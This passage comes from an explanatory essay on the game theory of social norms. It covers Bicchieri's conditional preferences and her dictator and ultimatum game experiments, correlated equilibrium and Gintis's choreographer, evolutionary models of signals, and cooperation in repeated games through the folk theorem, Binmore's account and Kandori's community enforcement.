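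The condition for cooperating is stricter if Bicchieri's utility function applies whatever the stranger's type. The function subtracts a penalty for a violation from the victim's utility as well as the violator's, so cooperating with a defector yields −3k instead of 0. The condition becomes p > (3k + 1)/(6k − 1), and a player with k = 1 should cooperate only if p is above 80%.

The two versions differ even more for people who care strongly about the norm. In the first, the required probability falls towards zero as k rises, so a very sensitive player would cooperate with almost anyone. This is close to the unconditional commitment that Bicchieri calls moral. In the second, the probability never falls below one half. The second version therefore fits the idea of a conditional preference better, although it must explain why the victim would suffer beyond the material loss, which might be because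 of resentment.

Both calculations assume that a norm follower will cooperate, but a follower's preference is conditional too. Two people who would each cooperate with a cooperator may both defect if each doubts the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a large group of thieves moving into an honest community. The original members would gradually stop expecting honesty and lose their reason to be honest, even if their sensitivity to the norm had not changed.

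### What people do when the expectations conflict

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested the two kinds of expectation with a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. They told some dictators what most participants in an earlier session had done, and others what most had said one ought to do. For each kind of information, one group heard that the majority favoured generosity and another that it favoured selfishness. Other groups received both kinds.

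When the messages did not conflict, both kinds influenced what dictators expected and how much they gave. When one message pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the information about what people had done affected behaviour. Expectations about what other dictators thought one ought to do had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for expectations about what those dictators actually did.

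Bicchieri's account predicts part of this. If people learn that most others were selfish, the empirical condition fails, and hearing that most others approve of generosity should not be enough to make them generous. The design also rules out the possibility that people follow the majority because they gain by matching others, as drivers do. A dictator's payoff does not depend on what other dictators choose.

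The result gives less support to the claim that normative expectations are necessary. If dictators follow the majority's behaviour even when they hear that the majority approves of something else, empirical expectations alone seem to explain their choices, as they would for a convention. But people may treat what others do as better evidence of what they approve of than what they say, in which case the information about behaviour would have changed both expectations.

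### What people do when nobody can tell

Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), in *Behaving as expected*, varied what people could know about each other's choices in an ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer offers a division of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The proposer could choose $5 each, $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder, or a coin flip between these two divisions. Most participants believed that a majority considered both the equal split and the coin flip fair. The coin flip would also earn proposers more than the equal split, $6.50 on average, if responders accepted either result.

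Each participant played under three conditions:

- With full information, responders knew about the coin and could see whether the proposer had used it. Proposers chose the coin more often here than in the other conditions.
- With private information, responders did not know that the coin was available, and proposers knew this. Proposers chose the equal split considerably more often than the coin.
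- With limited information, responders knew about the coin but could not tell whether a division came from the coin or directly from the proposer. The most frequent choice was to take $8 and offer $2.

In the third condition, a proposer could take the $8 and let the responder think the split might have been bad luck. Bicchieri and Chavez, in *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, call the deliberate, private violation of a norm "norm evasion". They use "norm manipulation" for choosing the interpretation of a norm that suits one best. A proposer who prefers the coin to the equal split when both count as fair seems to be manipulating the norm.

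An experiment by Erte Xiao and Bicchieri (2010) suggests that people also choose between norms in this way. An investor could send money to a trustee, who could then send some back. When they started with equal amounts, returning money would both reciprocate and reduce inequality, and most trustees returned some. When the investor started with twice as much, returning money would have increased inequality, and most trustees kept everything. These trustees could follow a norm of reciprocity or a norm of equality, and they tended to follow the one that paid them more.

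The ultimatum game results show that beliefs about fairness affect behaviour, but not why. Openly choosing an $8 offer risks rejection, which would leave the proposer with nothing, whereas a responder who suspects that the coin produced the offer may accept it. Proposers who cared only about money could therefore behave differently in the two conditions. Bicchieri's function can also explain the difference without any change in k, because the risk of rejection lowers the expected material payoff from an open violation. But k is supposed to measure how much the norm matters to proposers themselves, and the responder loses the same amount whether or not the loss can be traced to the proposer's choice. The frequent evasion suggests that k was small for many proposers, and that they had complied mainly because responders could see their choice and reject the offer.

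### Expectations that the account takes as given

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, which Bicchieri co-wrote, calls her account a "rational reconstruction" of what a social norm is. It acknowledges that the account does not show how people reach these equilibria or how their expectations become self-fulfilling. The account has this limit even if Bicchieri is right that norms are equilibria. Critics who deny that they are have further objections.

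In the worked example, suppose that nobody yet follows a norm of cooperation. A player who knows this has no empirical expectation that others will cooperate, so the conditional preference has no effect and the game is still the original dilemma. The first person to cooperate gets 0 but would have got 1 by defecting. The norm can change the players' preferences only after enough of them believe that others follow it. Bicchieri therefore says that norms of cooperation are "never born as equilibria" of the dilemmas they transform.

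She suggests elsewhere that such norms begin in small groups, whose members meet repeatedly and can retaliate against free riders. People who learn to cooperate there then keep cooperating with strangers by default, until they lose too much by it. This explanation relies on repeated interaction to start cooperation, whereas Ken Binmore relies on it throughout. He looks for equilibria of the repeated game without assuming that a norm changes anyone's preferences. Repetition could also explain why people come to expect cooperation from one another. It is less clear how it would lead them to believe that others think they ought to cooperate, and the encyclopedia article lists the origin of such normative expectations as an open question.

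## Shared signals that tell players which equilibrium to play

Drivers who meet head-on need to do the same thing, but when two roads cross, one driver should stop while the other goes. *Convention for One Thought* calls games like the crossing complementary, because the players must take different actions. A rule that gives everyone the same instruction cannot solve these games, so the drivers need something that distinguishes them, such as which one has a green light.

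### A traffic light and a game of chicken

In Lahno's version of the crossing, a driver who stops gets 1 whatever the other does, and a driver who goes gets 2 if the other stops and 0 if they collide. The game has two equilibria in which one driver stops and the other goes, and a traffic light selects between them. But traffic lights usually also show red in both directions for a short time so that cars can clear the junction. Both drivers then stop, which is not an equilibrium of the underlying game because either would gain by going.

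When both lights are red, both drivers stop because neither can see the other's light. For a driver facing a red light, going yields 2 if the other light is also red and 0 if it is green, so going beats stopping only if the other light is more likely to be red than green. Drivers do best to obey as long as both lights are red no more often than each is green.

This is a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each player follows advice from a shared signal, and none gains by ignoring it. In symbols, let p(a, b) be the probability that the signal advises the row player to choose a and the column player to choose b. For every piece of advice a and every alternative x, the row player must find that

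Σ p(a, b) u₁(a, b) ≥ Σ p(a, b) u₁(x, b),

where the sums run over the column player's strategies b. The same must hold for the column player. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's advice carries no information about the other's.

Aumann's best-known example is the game of chicken, which also fits two drivers at a crossing:

| | Other stops | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6, 6 | **2**, **7** |
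| Go | **7**, **2** | 0, 0 |

The game has a mixed equilibrium besides the two in bold. If the other driver stops with probability s, stopping yields 6s + 2(1 − s) and going yields 7s. These are equal when s = 2/3, so each driver stops two-thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. They crash one time in nine.

Now suppose that a device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. If both obey, each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. Neither gains by disobeying:

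- A driver who hears "go" knows that the other has heard "stop". Going yields 7 and stopping yields 6.
- A driver who hears "stop" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either. Stopping yields (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going yields (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

The advice has to be private, because if both drivers knew that both had heard "stop", each would go. A public coin toss can only select between equilibria of the original game, and a fair toss between the two in bold gives each driver 4.5 on average, less than the mixed equilibrium gives. No public signal can give both drivers 5, because the two payoffs add up to at most 28/3 in any equilibrium of the original game.

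A device could also advise both drivers to stop more often than one time in three. If it does so with probability b, and otherwise picks each of the two outcomes in bold with equal probability, obeying remains best as long as b is at most 1/2. At that limit each driver gets 5.25 on average. Above it, a driver told to stop does better by going, because the other driver is likely enough to stop too.

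### Gintis's choreographer

Herbert Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, bases a theory of norms on shared signals. He treats a social norm as a "choreographer", an extra player who observes some feature of the world and advises everyone what to do. Following the norm is then a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, though it need not be an equilibrium of the underlying game. His main example is traffic lights, which he calls both a norm and a convention.

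Another of his examples is property, in a contest like Sugden's where each side can fight or back down, here over a territory worth v. If both fight, each gets (v − w)/2 on average, where w is the loss from injury and is greater than v. If both back down, each averages v/2. If the contestants can't be told apart, the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is for each to fight with probability v/w. With v = 4 and w = 6, they fight two-thirds of the time and average 2/3 each. If instead whoever arrived first fights and the latecomer backs down, nobody is injured and each averages 2, assuming that each is first half the time. Against people who follow this rule, someone who always fought would average 1.5, and someone who always backed down would average 1.

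Gintis argues that correlated equilibrium also demands less of the players than Nash equilibrium does. He relies on a theorem that Aumann published in 1987, in which each possible state of the world specifies what every player does and knows. If all players start with the same probabilities for these states (a "common prior") and each chooses what is best given their own information, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. The proof treats the state as the signal and each player's choice as the advice. Since each player is already choosing what is best given their information, nobody can expect to gain by departing from the advice.

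Gintis attributes the common prior to a shared culture, but it is still a strong assumption. Players whose priors differ slightly will still follow the advice if doing so is strictly better than the alternatives. With Aumann's device, a driver who hears "stop" should obey as long as they think the other driver is no more than two-thirds likely to have heard it too. The true probability is one half, so a driver who slightly overestimates it will still stop, but one who puts it at 80% will go. Gintis accepts that his analysis fails when people disagree fundamentally about how their society works.

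The theorem also requires the choreographer to know at least as much as every player. Gintis illustrates what happens otherwise with police officers who are supposed to report every criminal they catch. Filing a report costs an officer f, which is higher if, say, the criminal offers a bribe, and an accurate report earns the officer a reward r. Only the officer knows f, so the norm cannot depend on it, and a purely self-interested officer will ignore the norm whenever f is greater than r. Gintis's solution is a "normative predisposition" of strength α, meaning that a person prefers to follow the norm unless doing something else would gain them more than α. If f is always below r + α, every officer reports every criminal. For example, if the reward is 5 and filing costs 3 normally but 9 when there is a bribe, α must be above 4 for officers to report even the criminals who offer bribes.

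Gintis takes this to explain why people associate norms with morality, and honesty with what someone does when nobody is watching. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* distinguishes norms that transform payoffs from norms that help people select an equilibrium. The predisposition α, unlike the signal, belongs to the first group. In the police example, it has the same effect on the calculation as a higher reward.

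Without this addition, no signal can make cooperation rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better whatever the other player does. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so α must be at least 2 to sustain a norm of cooperation. A player with so strong a predisposition would follow advice to cooperate even with a known defector, since defecting would then gain only 1. Bicchieri's norm follower would not, because that player's preference depends on what others do. Correlated equilibrium is therefore better at explaining norms that help people avoid collisions and fights than norms against free-riding.

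### Conventions and institutions as correlated equilibria

Herrmann and Skyrms (2025) explain in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions* that Peter Vanderschraaf applied Aumann's idea to Lewis's theory of convention in 1995, replacing Lewis's requirement of a Nash equilibrium with that of a correlated equilibrium. The change suits one of Lewis's examples. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. The two people used who had called whom to settle who would ring back. Skyrms adds that some of Vanderschraaf's conventions are more efficient than any that Lewis's definition allows.

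Vanderschraaf also requires that people want their intended actions to be common knowledge. Taken literally, this would exclude Aumann's device. A driver who hears "stop" expects a payoff of 4, but if the other driver knew about that signal, they would certainly go, and the first driver's payoff would fall to 2. The requirement fits the Oberlin callers better, because each wants the other to know who will call back.

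The philosopher Francesco Guala, with Frank Hindriks, extends the approach to institutions, which they describe as rules in equilibrium. A rule such as "the first to arrive owns the land" summarises a correlated equilibrium in words, which people can use to decide what to do. According to *The nature and significance of social ontology*, equilibrium theorists used to consider such rules redundant, while theorists who emphasised rules objected to explaining behaviour by rational choice. On the combined view, people follow the rule because of their incentives, and they use it to identify which of many possible signals to act on.

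### Where the signal comes from

All these accounts start with a signal that people already notice and interpret in compatible ways. For example, somebody designed and installed the traffic light, and drivers had to learn that red means stop. Lahno objects that a theory of this kind can explain why people follow a norm they expect others to follow, but not why they have that expectation. Gintis largely concedes this. In a 2009 book that Lahno quotes, he writes that the theory gives no reason "why players would have common priors" or why they would choose one equilibrium over another.

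Lahno suggests that a norm's motivating power could fill the gap. If everyone knew that enough people would follow the norm regardless of what they expected others to do, the rest would have a reason to follow it too. Gintis's predisposition resembles the motivation Lahno describes, but Gintis uses it only to explain why people follow a norm even when it leaves them worse off, not why they settle on a particular equilibrium. It would also have to be a predisposition to follow a particular norm, which again raises the question of where that norm came from.

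Many signals could prevent conflict, which makes it hard to explain why players use a particular one. The biologist Ilan Eshel pointed out in 2005 that giving way to the person with the longer thumb would prevent fights over territory just as well as giving way to the owner. Each signal can also be used in two opposite ways. Under Sugden's possession rule the owner fights and the challenger gives way, but the reverse would also work. Biologists have proposed reasons why the owner usually fights. For example, a territory may be worth more to an owner who already knows where to find food in it. Such reasons explain which way people or animals use a given signal, but not why they use ownership rather than thumb length.

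### Signals that evolve

The theoretical biologists Morsky and Akçay (2019) offer a reply in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*. In their model, signals are events that have no effect on payoffs and no meaning of their own. *How superstitions spread* (2019), an article from their university, gives the example of a cyclist who sees a black cat as he and another cyclist approach a crossing. He may come to believe that a black cat means "stop", or that the other cyclist will stop. Such a belief can benefit the cyclist if other cyclists have compatible superstitions.

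A norm in this model consists of a prescription, which links each event to an action, and a description, which links each event to what others will do. People follow the prescription only if it is the best reply to the behaviour described. They accumulate beliefs at random and imitate the beliefs of successful people, so some norms spread and others disappear. Morsky and Akçay prove that a norm can resist replacement by other norms only if it is consistent, meaning that its prescription is a best reply when other people follow the same norm. A population can therefore come to coordinate using shared signals, as drivers do with a traffic light, without anyone planning it.

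*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) simplifies the model. The standard example uses Aumann's payoffs divided by two, so its results apply to the crossing above. Each driver sees one of two signals and can follow it, do the opposite, always go, or play the mixed equilibrium. Strategies spread by replicator dynamics, meaning that each one's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average.

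The model explains well how drivers could begin to use a signal. If nearly everyone plays the mixed equilibrium, every strategy averages 14/3 against them, so a driver who follows the signal loses nothing. Two followers who meet average 5 each with Aumann's device, so a few followers are enough to start the norm spreading. In Puelma Touzel's calculations, changing the population's composition by one part in a thousand moved it away from the mixed equilibrium.

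Which norm takes over depends on b, the probability that both drivers see "stop". Almost any starting population ends up following the signal when b is 1/2, but a substantial share end up doing the opposite when b is 1/5, because the two norms become more alike as b falls. If the drivers never see the same signal, "go on red" works exactly as well as "stop on red", and which one takes over depends only on the starting population.

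The analysis probably overstates how often the opposite norm could last, because it leaves out drivers who always stop. Puelma Touzel excludes this strategy on the grounds that it is never rational, but stopping is the best reply to someone who always goes. With Aumann's payoffs and b = 1/4, drivers who all do the opposite of the signal get 3.375 each. A driver who always stopped would get 3.5 against them, so that strategy could spread. When it is included, the opposite norm is stable only if b is below 1/5, rather than below 1/3.

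### What the evolutionary models assume

Both models start with no connection between any event and stopping or going. They derive what a signal means and the conditions under which people will follow it, but they assume that the environment supplies suitable signals. Puelma Touzel assumes that the drivers have already picked out which signals to attend to, that there are as many signals as actions, and that the probability of each combination stays fixed.

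Morsky and Akçay find that these probabilities can make a social dilemma worse as well as better. In Chicken, for example, suppose a faulty device tells both drivers to go almost one time in six, tells both to stop slightly more than one time in six, and otherwise tells one to stop and the other to go. Puelma Touzel's conditions imply that each driver should still obey if the other does. Yet each has an expected payoff of only about 4, which is less than they would get by ignoring the device and playing the mixed equilibrium. So even if evolution gives people a signal that no individual has a reason to abandon, they may be worse off than they would be without it.

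In an appendix, Puelma Touzel tries to replace the outside source of signals with the drivers' own actions in the previous round. If pairs of drivers have been coordinating, their past actions already have the correlation that the signal must provide, so following them reproduces the same pattern and the norm is stable by construction. This explains how coordination can continue once the correlation exists, but not how the correlation first arose.

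Herrmann and Skyrms go further by letting new signals enter as the population evolves. Their simulated population begins with one individual who always fights over a resource and one who always backs down. Each individual has an unlimited number of randomly assigned visible traits, such as thumb length or feather brightness. Occasionally, a newcomer arrives with a strategy based on a trait that nobody has used before, such as "fight if my thumb is longer, otherwise back down", or its opposite. Strategies that earn more produce more offspring. Individuals who share such a strategy earn an average of 2 when they meet, compared with 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium.

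Populations often failed to settle on a shared signal. Herrmann and Skyrms counted a convention as having taken over if more than 75% of the population used the same signal in the same way. By that measure, a convention had taken over in 5.6% of 500 runs after 100 rounds and in 26.2% after 600. The proportion was still rising when they reached the limit of their computing power, so more of the runs might eventually have produced a convention. The first signal invented had an advantage, as expected if people try the most salient signal first, but in a separate set of runs 40.6% of the successful conventions used a later invention.

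This comes closest to answering Eshel, because the modellers do not choose the winning signal in advance. But they still supply the list of traits, and every newcomer starts with a strategy that compares its own trait with its opponent's, so two individuals with the same strategy never choose the same action. The simulations therefore show how a population can settle on one of many usable signals when its members already know how to use them.

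## Repetition: how future dealings make cooperation an equilibrium

A shared signal cannot sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once. But neighbours, colleagues and trading partners usually expect to deal with each other again, so each can make their next move depend on what the other does now. A player who defects today may then lose more later than they gain today.

Suppose two players repeat the dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after every round there is a probability d that they will play another. The expected number of further rounds is d + d² + d³ + …, which equals d/(1 − d). If d = 0.9, they can expect nine more after every round they play. The variable d can also represent patience, as the weight players give to the next round's payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that it makes little mathematical difference which interpretation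 is used.

### Two ways to retaliate

One way to protect cooperation is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call the "grim" or "trigger" strategy. A player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. If both players follow this strategy, each gets 3 in every round. A player who defects gets 5 in that round and then 1 in every later round, since the best reply to constant defection is to defect too. Defecting therefore gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round. It does not pay when

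2 ≤ 2d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 1/2.

Waiting until the tenth or the hundredth round to defect makes no difference, because the expected future is the same in every round. The threat is also credible because, once someone has defected, each player expects the other to keep defecting, so cooperating would yield 0 instead of 1 and change nothing later.

A milder strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Someone who has defected can restore cooperation by cooperating once while the other retaliates. This gives a player more ways to profit from defecting, and each must be unprofitable:

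- Defecting in every round gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round, as before, so it does not pay if d ≥ 1/2.
- Defecting once and then cooperating yields 5 and 0 in two successive rounds instead of 3 and 3. This does not pay if 3 + 3d ≥ 5, or d ≥ 2/3.
- Defecting in every other round repeats the same exchange, so it does not pay under the same condition.

Because tit for tat's response depends only on the previous round, no more complicated plan can earn more than the best of these plans and steady cooperation. Tit for tat therefore sustains cooperation when d is at least 2/3. If d = 0.6, permanent retaliation would still deter defection, but a player facing tit for tat would earn about 7.8 in total by alternating between defection and cooperation, and only 7.5 by always cooperating.

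Tit for tat's threat is also less credible. If one player defects once and both then return to tit for tat, they will take turns defecting, and the victim will get 5, 0, 5, 0 in successive rounds. Forgiving the defection would give the victim 3 in every round, which is better whenever d is above 2/3, so a victim who looks ahead would rather not retaliate. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires that the strategies remain best replies whatever has already happened. Permanent retaliation meets this requirement, but tit for tat gives only a Nash equilibrium.

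The calculation extends to groups. In the earlier group of ten, a member who holds back gets 9 instead of 7. If everyone then stops contributing, that member loses 7 in each later round, so holding back brings no net gain when d is at least 2/9. The threshold is low because the penalty is large, but the nine members who did contribute also lose 7 in each later round.

### Why the end must stay open

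These results depend on the players not knowing which round will be the last. If they know they will play exactly 100 rounds, they will defect in the hundredth because nothing follows it. Nothing they do in the ninety-ninth round can change that, so they will defect in the ninety-ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

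According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the backward-induction argument against cooperation requires more than players knowing that their dealings will end someday. A shopkeeper and a customer know that they will not still be trading in a thousand years, but for the argument to apply, they would have to work out the exact day on which their future dealings stopped being worth protecting, and each would have to know that the other had done so. The article also reports that people behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. Even a slight chance that the other player is not perfectly rational can make it rational to cooperate for most of the game.

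### The folk theorem

Retaliation can support many patterns of play besides mutual cooperation. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because several of them formulated it independently in the early 1950s. According to the theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain any pattern of play that gives each player a higher average payoff than the lowest one the others could force on that player.

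The level to which the others can hold player i down is that player's minimax payoff:

vᵢ = min max uᵢ,

where the others choose their strategies to make i's best available payoff as small as possible, and i then chooses the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, vᵢ is 1, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply to that yields 1. A set of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it through some mixture of the game's outcomes, for instance by taking turns. The theorem then says:

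For every feasible (x₁, …, xₙ) with xᵢ > vᵢ for every player i, there is a number d* < 1 such that, whenever d > d*, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with average payoffs (x₁, …, xₙ).

In the proof, the players follow the chosen pattern until someone departs from it, and from then on they hold that person down to the minimax payoff. A departure brings a limited one-time gain and a loss in every later round, so no player benefits from it if the future matters enough. Binmore (2007) states in *The Origins of Fair Play* that, in practice, the players must be patient, expect to interact for the foreseeable future and be able to monitor one another without much effort.

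Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved versions of the theorem for players who discount the future and for games with a fixed end. In games with a fixed end, players can come close to any payoffs above the minimax level if the game is long and they are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs.

### From cooperation to selection

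The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely. Constant defection remains an equilibrium however high d is. There are also equilibria between constant defection and full cooperation, in which the players cooperate in any given fraction of rounds. For example, they might cooperate in every tenth round, defect in the rest, and respond to any departure with permanent defection. Each would average only 1.2 per round, but neither could gain by changing strategy alone if d were at least 0.94.

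Other equilibria are exploitative. Suppose Ann defects every second round while Bob always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. Ann averages 4 and Bob averages 1.5. Bob is most tempted to defect in the rounds when Ann cooperates, because he would get 5. But he would then get only 1 in each later round, so he does better to keep cooperating if d is at least about 0.85. A rule to choose only efficient equilibria would not protect Bob, because this one is already Pareto efficient.

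With so many equilibria, the theory is little help in predicting what people will do. Rasmusen (1992) showed that over any finite part of an infinitely repeated game, even perfect equilibrium places virtually no restriction on observable behaviour. Someone who watched a village for a year could therefore reconcile almost anything they saw with equilibrium play.

Repetition has replaced a problem of cooperation with a problem of selection. Skyrms makes the point by rewriting the repeated dilemma as a single choice between strategies. If d = 0.8, the expected totals are:

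| | Other retaliates | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, but retaliate | **15**, **15** | 4, 9 |
| Always defect | 9, 4 | **5**, **5** |

"Retaliate" can mean either of the two strategies above, since both give these totals. The resulting game is a stag hunt. Cooperating is the better choice for anyone who thinks the other player is more than one-seventh likely to do the same, so it takes some trust, though much less than Skyrms's hunters needed. A norm can supply that trust. Lahno suggests that "cooperate with those known to you as cooperators" could work in a repeated dilemma the way a rule about where to meet works for Adam and Berta. The table leaves out all other strategies, including Ann's, so the real selection problem is much larger.

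### Seeing, remembering and making mistakes

A player who uses tit for tat must recognise the other player and remember their last move. Permanent retaliation requires knowing whether the other player has ever defected. With the payoffs used here, a player who cooperates and receives 0 instead of 3 can infer that the other defected. But real payoffs also depend on luck, and a business partner who sees poor profits may not know whether the other partner slacked or sales were bad.

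Suppose that a defection is detected with probability m, and that the defector learns at once whether it has been. Defecting then gains 2 and loses 2d/(1 − d) with probability m, so permanent retaliation deters it only when d ≥ 1/(1 + m). This threshold is 1/2 when every defection is detected, 2/3 when half are, and about 0.91 when one in ten is. This is one reason Bicchieri and others look for the origins of cooperation in small groups.

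Mistakes do more damage. If two players use permanent retaliation and each defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the first accident will come after about 50 rounds on average, and they will never cooperate again. Under tit for tat, an accident starts a chain of alternating defections that lasts until another accident changes the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a long game, any error rate between zero and one half gives two such players the same average payoff as choosing at random. With the payoffs used here, that average is (3 + 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2.25, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

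The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. Let g be the probability of cooperating after the other player defects. In a long game, a player who defects once gains 2 and then loses 3 with probability 1 − g, so a single defection brings no net gain if g is at most 1/3. A player who always defects averages 1 + 4g, which is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if g is at most 1/2. Both conditions hold only if g is at most 1/3. This limit agrees with a formula that Per Molander published in 1985, although the encyclopedia article that quotes the formula gives the result as 25%.

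Tit for tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. But its success depended on its opponents and on the absence of errors. It came sixth of 21 in a tournament that altered 10% of moves at random, and fourteenth of 50 in one that closely repeated Axelrod's design about twenty years later. These results give no reason to think reciprocity must take this form.

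### Binmore's game of life

Binmore bases a general theory of norms on the folk theorem. He regards social life as an indefinitely repeated "game of life" and norms as devices for selecting among its equilibria. He argues that only equilibria can last, because nobody stands outside the game to enforce anything else. Police officers and judges are players too, and the law works only as long as enforcing it suits them.

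On this view, theorists who try to explain cooperation in the one-shot dilemma have chosen a game that lacks every condition for it. Where those conditions hold, self-interest is enough to sustain cooperation. Vampire bats die if they find no blood for several nights, and they share blood with unrelated roostmates who have helped them before. Diamond traders in Antwerp hand one another stones to examine without written contracts, and shut out anyone they suspect of cheating. Most punishment is much milder than exclusion, because the next offender may be the punisher or a friend. People greet an offender a little more coolly, often without noticing. Hunter-gatherers laugh at a persistent offender, then stop speaking to them, and expel them only as a last resort.

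People also cooperate in laboratory games with strangers they will never meet again, which seems to count against the view that cooperation depends on future dealings. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, accepts that somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks they are following a norm adapted to the repeated games of everyday life and have not yet learned that the laboratory game is different. If so, they should stop cooperating with practice against changing partners. He cites two surveys of collective-goods experiments, both of which found that about 90% of subjects ended up contributing nothing.

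His best example comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who asked members of the Orma, an East African people, to play a collective-good game. Her research assistants immediately recognised it as *harambee*, the custom of collecting contributions in a village for projects such as a school. The players contributed generously even though the game, unlike harambee, had no penalty for holding back. Ensminger suggested that they did so because the game resembled the custom.

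Binmore concludes that we need not attribute new preferences to the players. He does not deny that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, but he doubts that such motives can sustain large-scale cooperation. He argues that a preference inferred from beginners' choices fails to predict what the same people do after practice, or what beginners do in another society. People continue to reject low offers in the ultimatum game, but any division of the money can be a Nash equilibrium outcome of that game, so players who bring a norm of fair division have little to unlearn.

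### Can the two accounts be combined?

Bicchieri models a single encounter, in which a norm changes what people prefer. Bicchieri and Sontuoso agree with Binmore that norms are not fixed preferences for fairness, because what counts as fair varies between groups and situations. It therefore seems natural to combine the two accounts by letting the norm change the payoffs of each round, as Bicchieri proposes, and repeating that game.

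The mathematics is easy. With sensitivity k to the norm, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 − 3k instead of 2, so permanent retaliation sustains cooperation when

d ≥ (2 − 3k)/(4 − 3k),

for k up to 2/3. If k = 1/3, the norm alone is too weak to make cooperation an equilibrium, but it lowers the required d from 1/2 to 1/3.

*Social Norms: Repeated Interactions, Punishment, and Context Dependence* (Jonathan Grose and Cedric Paternotte, 2013) argues that the accounts cannot simply be joined in this way, because they treat punishment differently. Bicchieri treats fear of punishment as one reason preferences change, while Binmore treats punishment as a move in the game, such as defecting in the next round. Someone applying the combined model to a real sanction would not know which treatment of punishment to use.

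If k in the formula above includes fear of the other player's retaliation, the same loss counts twice, once in k and once in the later rounds. But k need not include that fear. Grose and Paternotte themselves cite Daniel Hausman's observation that Bicchieri's function lowers a player's utility when anyone breaks the norm, which fear of being punished oneself would not do. If k stands only for other motives, such as accepting that others' expectations are reasonable, the combined calculation makes sense, but Bicchieri would then have to represent fear of punishment separately.

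Binmore's treatment has its own drawback. If defection is both the offence and the penalty, an observer cannot tell from one defection whether a player is breaking a norm or enforcing it. Nothing in the strategies distinguishes punishment from any other response to earlier behaviour.

Grose and Paternotte also argue that neither account specifies when a norm should change as people continue to play. They discuss an experiment by Isaac and Walker (1988) with two successive sets of ten collective-good games. Contributions usually fell over time, but when subjects could talk before a set, they contributed more, and their contributions sometimes rose. Rising contributions are hard for Binmore's account to explain, because in any equilibrium of a dilemma with a known end, selfish players must cut back at least in the last round. He could answer that the subjects had not yet learned, or were still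 acting as they would in ordinary life. But this answer would fit any result unless he can say in advance how long learning takes.

Bicchieri's account is just as flexible, because any change in behaviour might reflect a change in expectations that brought a different norm into force. Bicchieri would also predict the usual decline in contributions, since people who see others holding back stop expecting them to conform and so stop contributing themselves. The decline is therefore weaker evidence for Binmore than he suggests.

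### Which game is the underlying one?

Material payoffs alone can describe a repeated game as well as a single round, but the claim that social norms are never equilibria depends on treating the dilemma played once as the underlying game. If two neighbours are likely to keep meeting, the repeated dilemma describes their situation better. Their rule of returning favours then resembles a convention, unlike the same rule between travellers who will never meet again. With permanent retaliation and the payoffs used here, the boundary between the two cases lies at d = 1/2, or higher if some defections go unseen.

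Whether a cooperative rule is an equilibrium therefore depends partly on facts missing from the one-round payoff matrix, such as how likely people are to meet again and what they can observe. Where these facts put d above the threshold, Binmore is right that cooperation needs no change in preferences, though something must still select that equilibrium. The accounts differ most where d is below the threshold and people know it. Binmore must then regard cooperation as a habit that will fade with experience, while Bicchieri can expect it to last as long as people believe that others conform and think they should.

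## Reputation and signalling: how conduct becomes information

The victim of a cheat can retaliate only if the two meet again. A trader who visits a different town every week may never see the same customer twice, so customers cannot protect themselves with tit for tat or permanent retaliation. Cheating can still be a mistake for the trader if it changes how later partners behave, for example because they hear of it.

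### Enforcement by a whole community

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) extended the folk theorem to communities whose members keep changing partners. He showed that members can sustain cooperation if they have reliable labels for strangers, and sometimes even if they know only their own experience.

Suppose everyone carries a label showing whether they are in good standing. Anyone who defects against a person in good standing gets a bad label for the next round, when they are supposed to cooperate while their partner defects. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used so far, a defector gains 2 now and gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round, so defecting brings no net gain if d is at least 2/3. A defector also does best to accept the punishment if d is at least 1/3, because resisting it yields 1 instead of 0 but prolongs the bad label. The partner has an incentive to punish,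 since defecting against a cooperator yields 5. This works even if the same two people never meet again. Kandori proved that, with suitable labels, patient people can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome.

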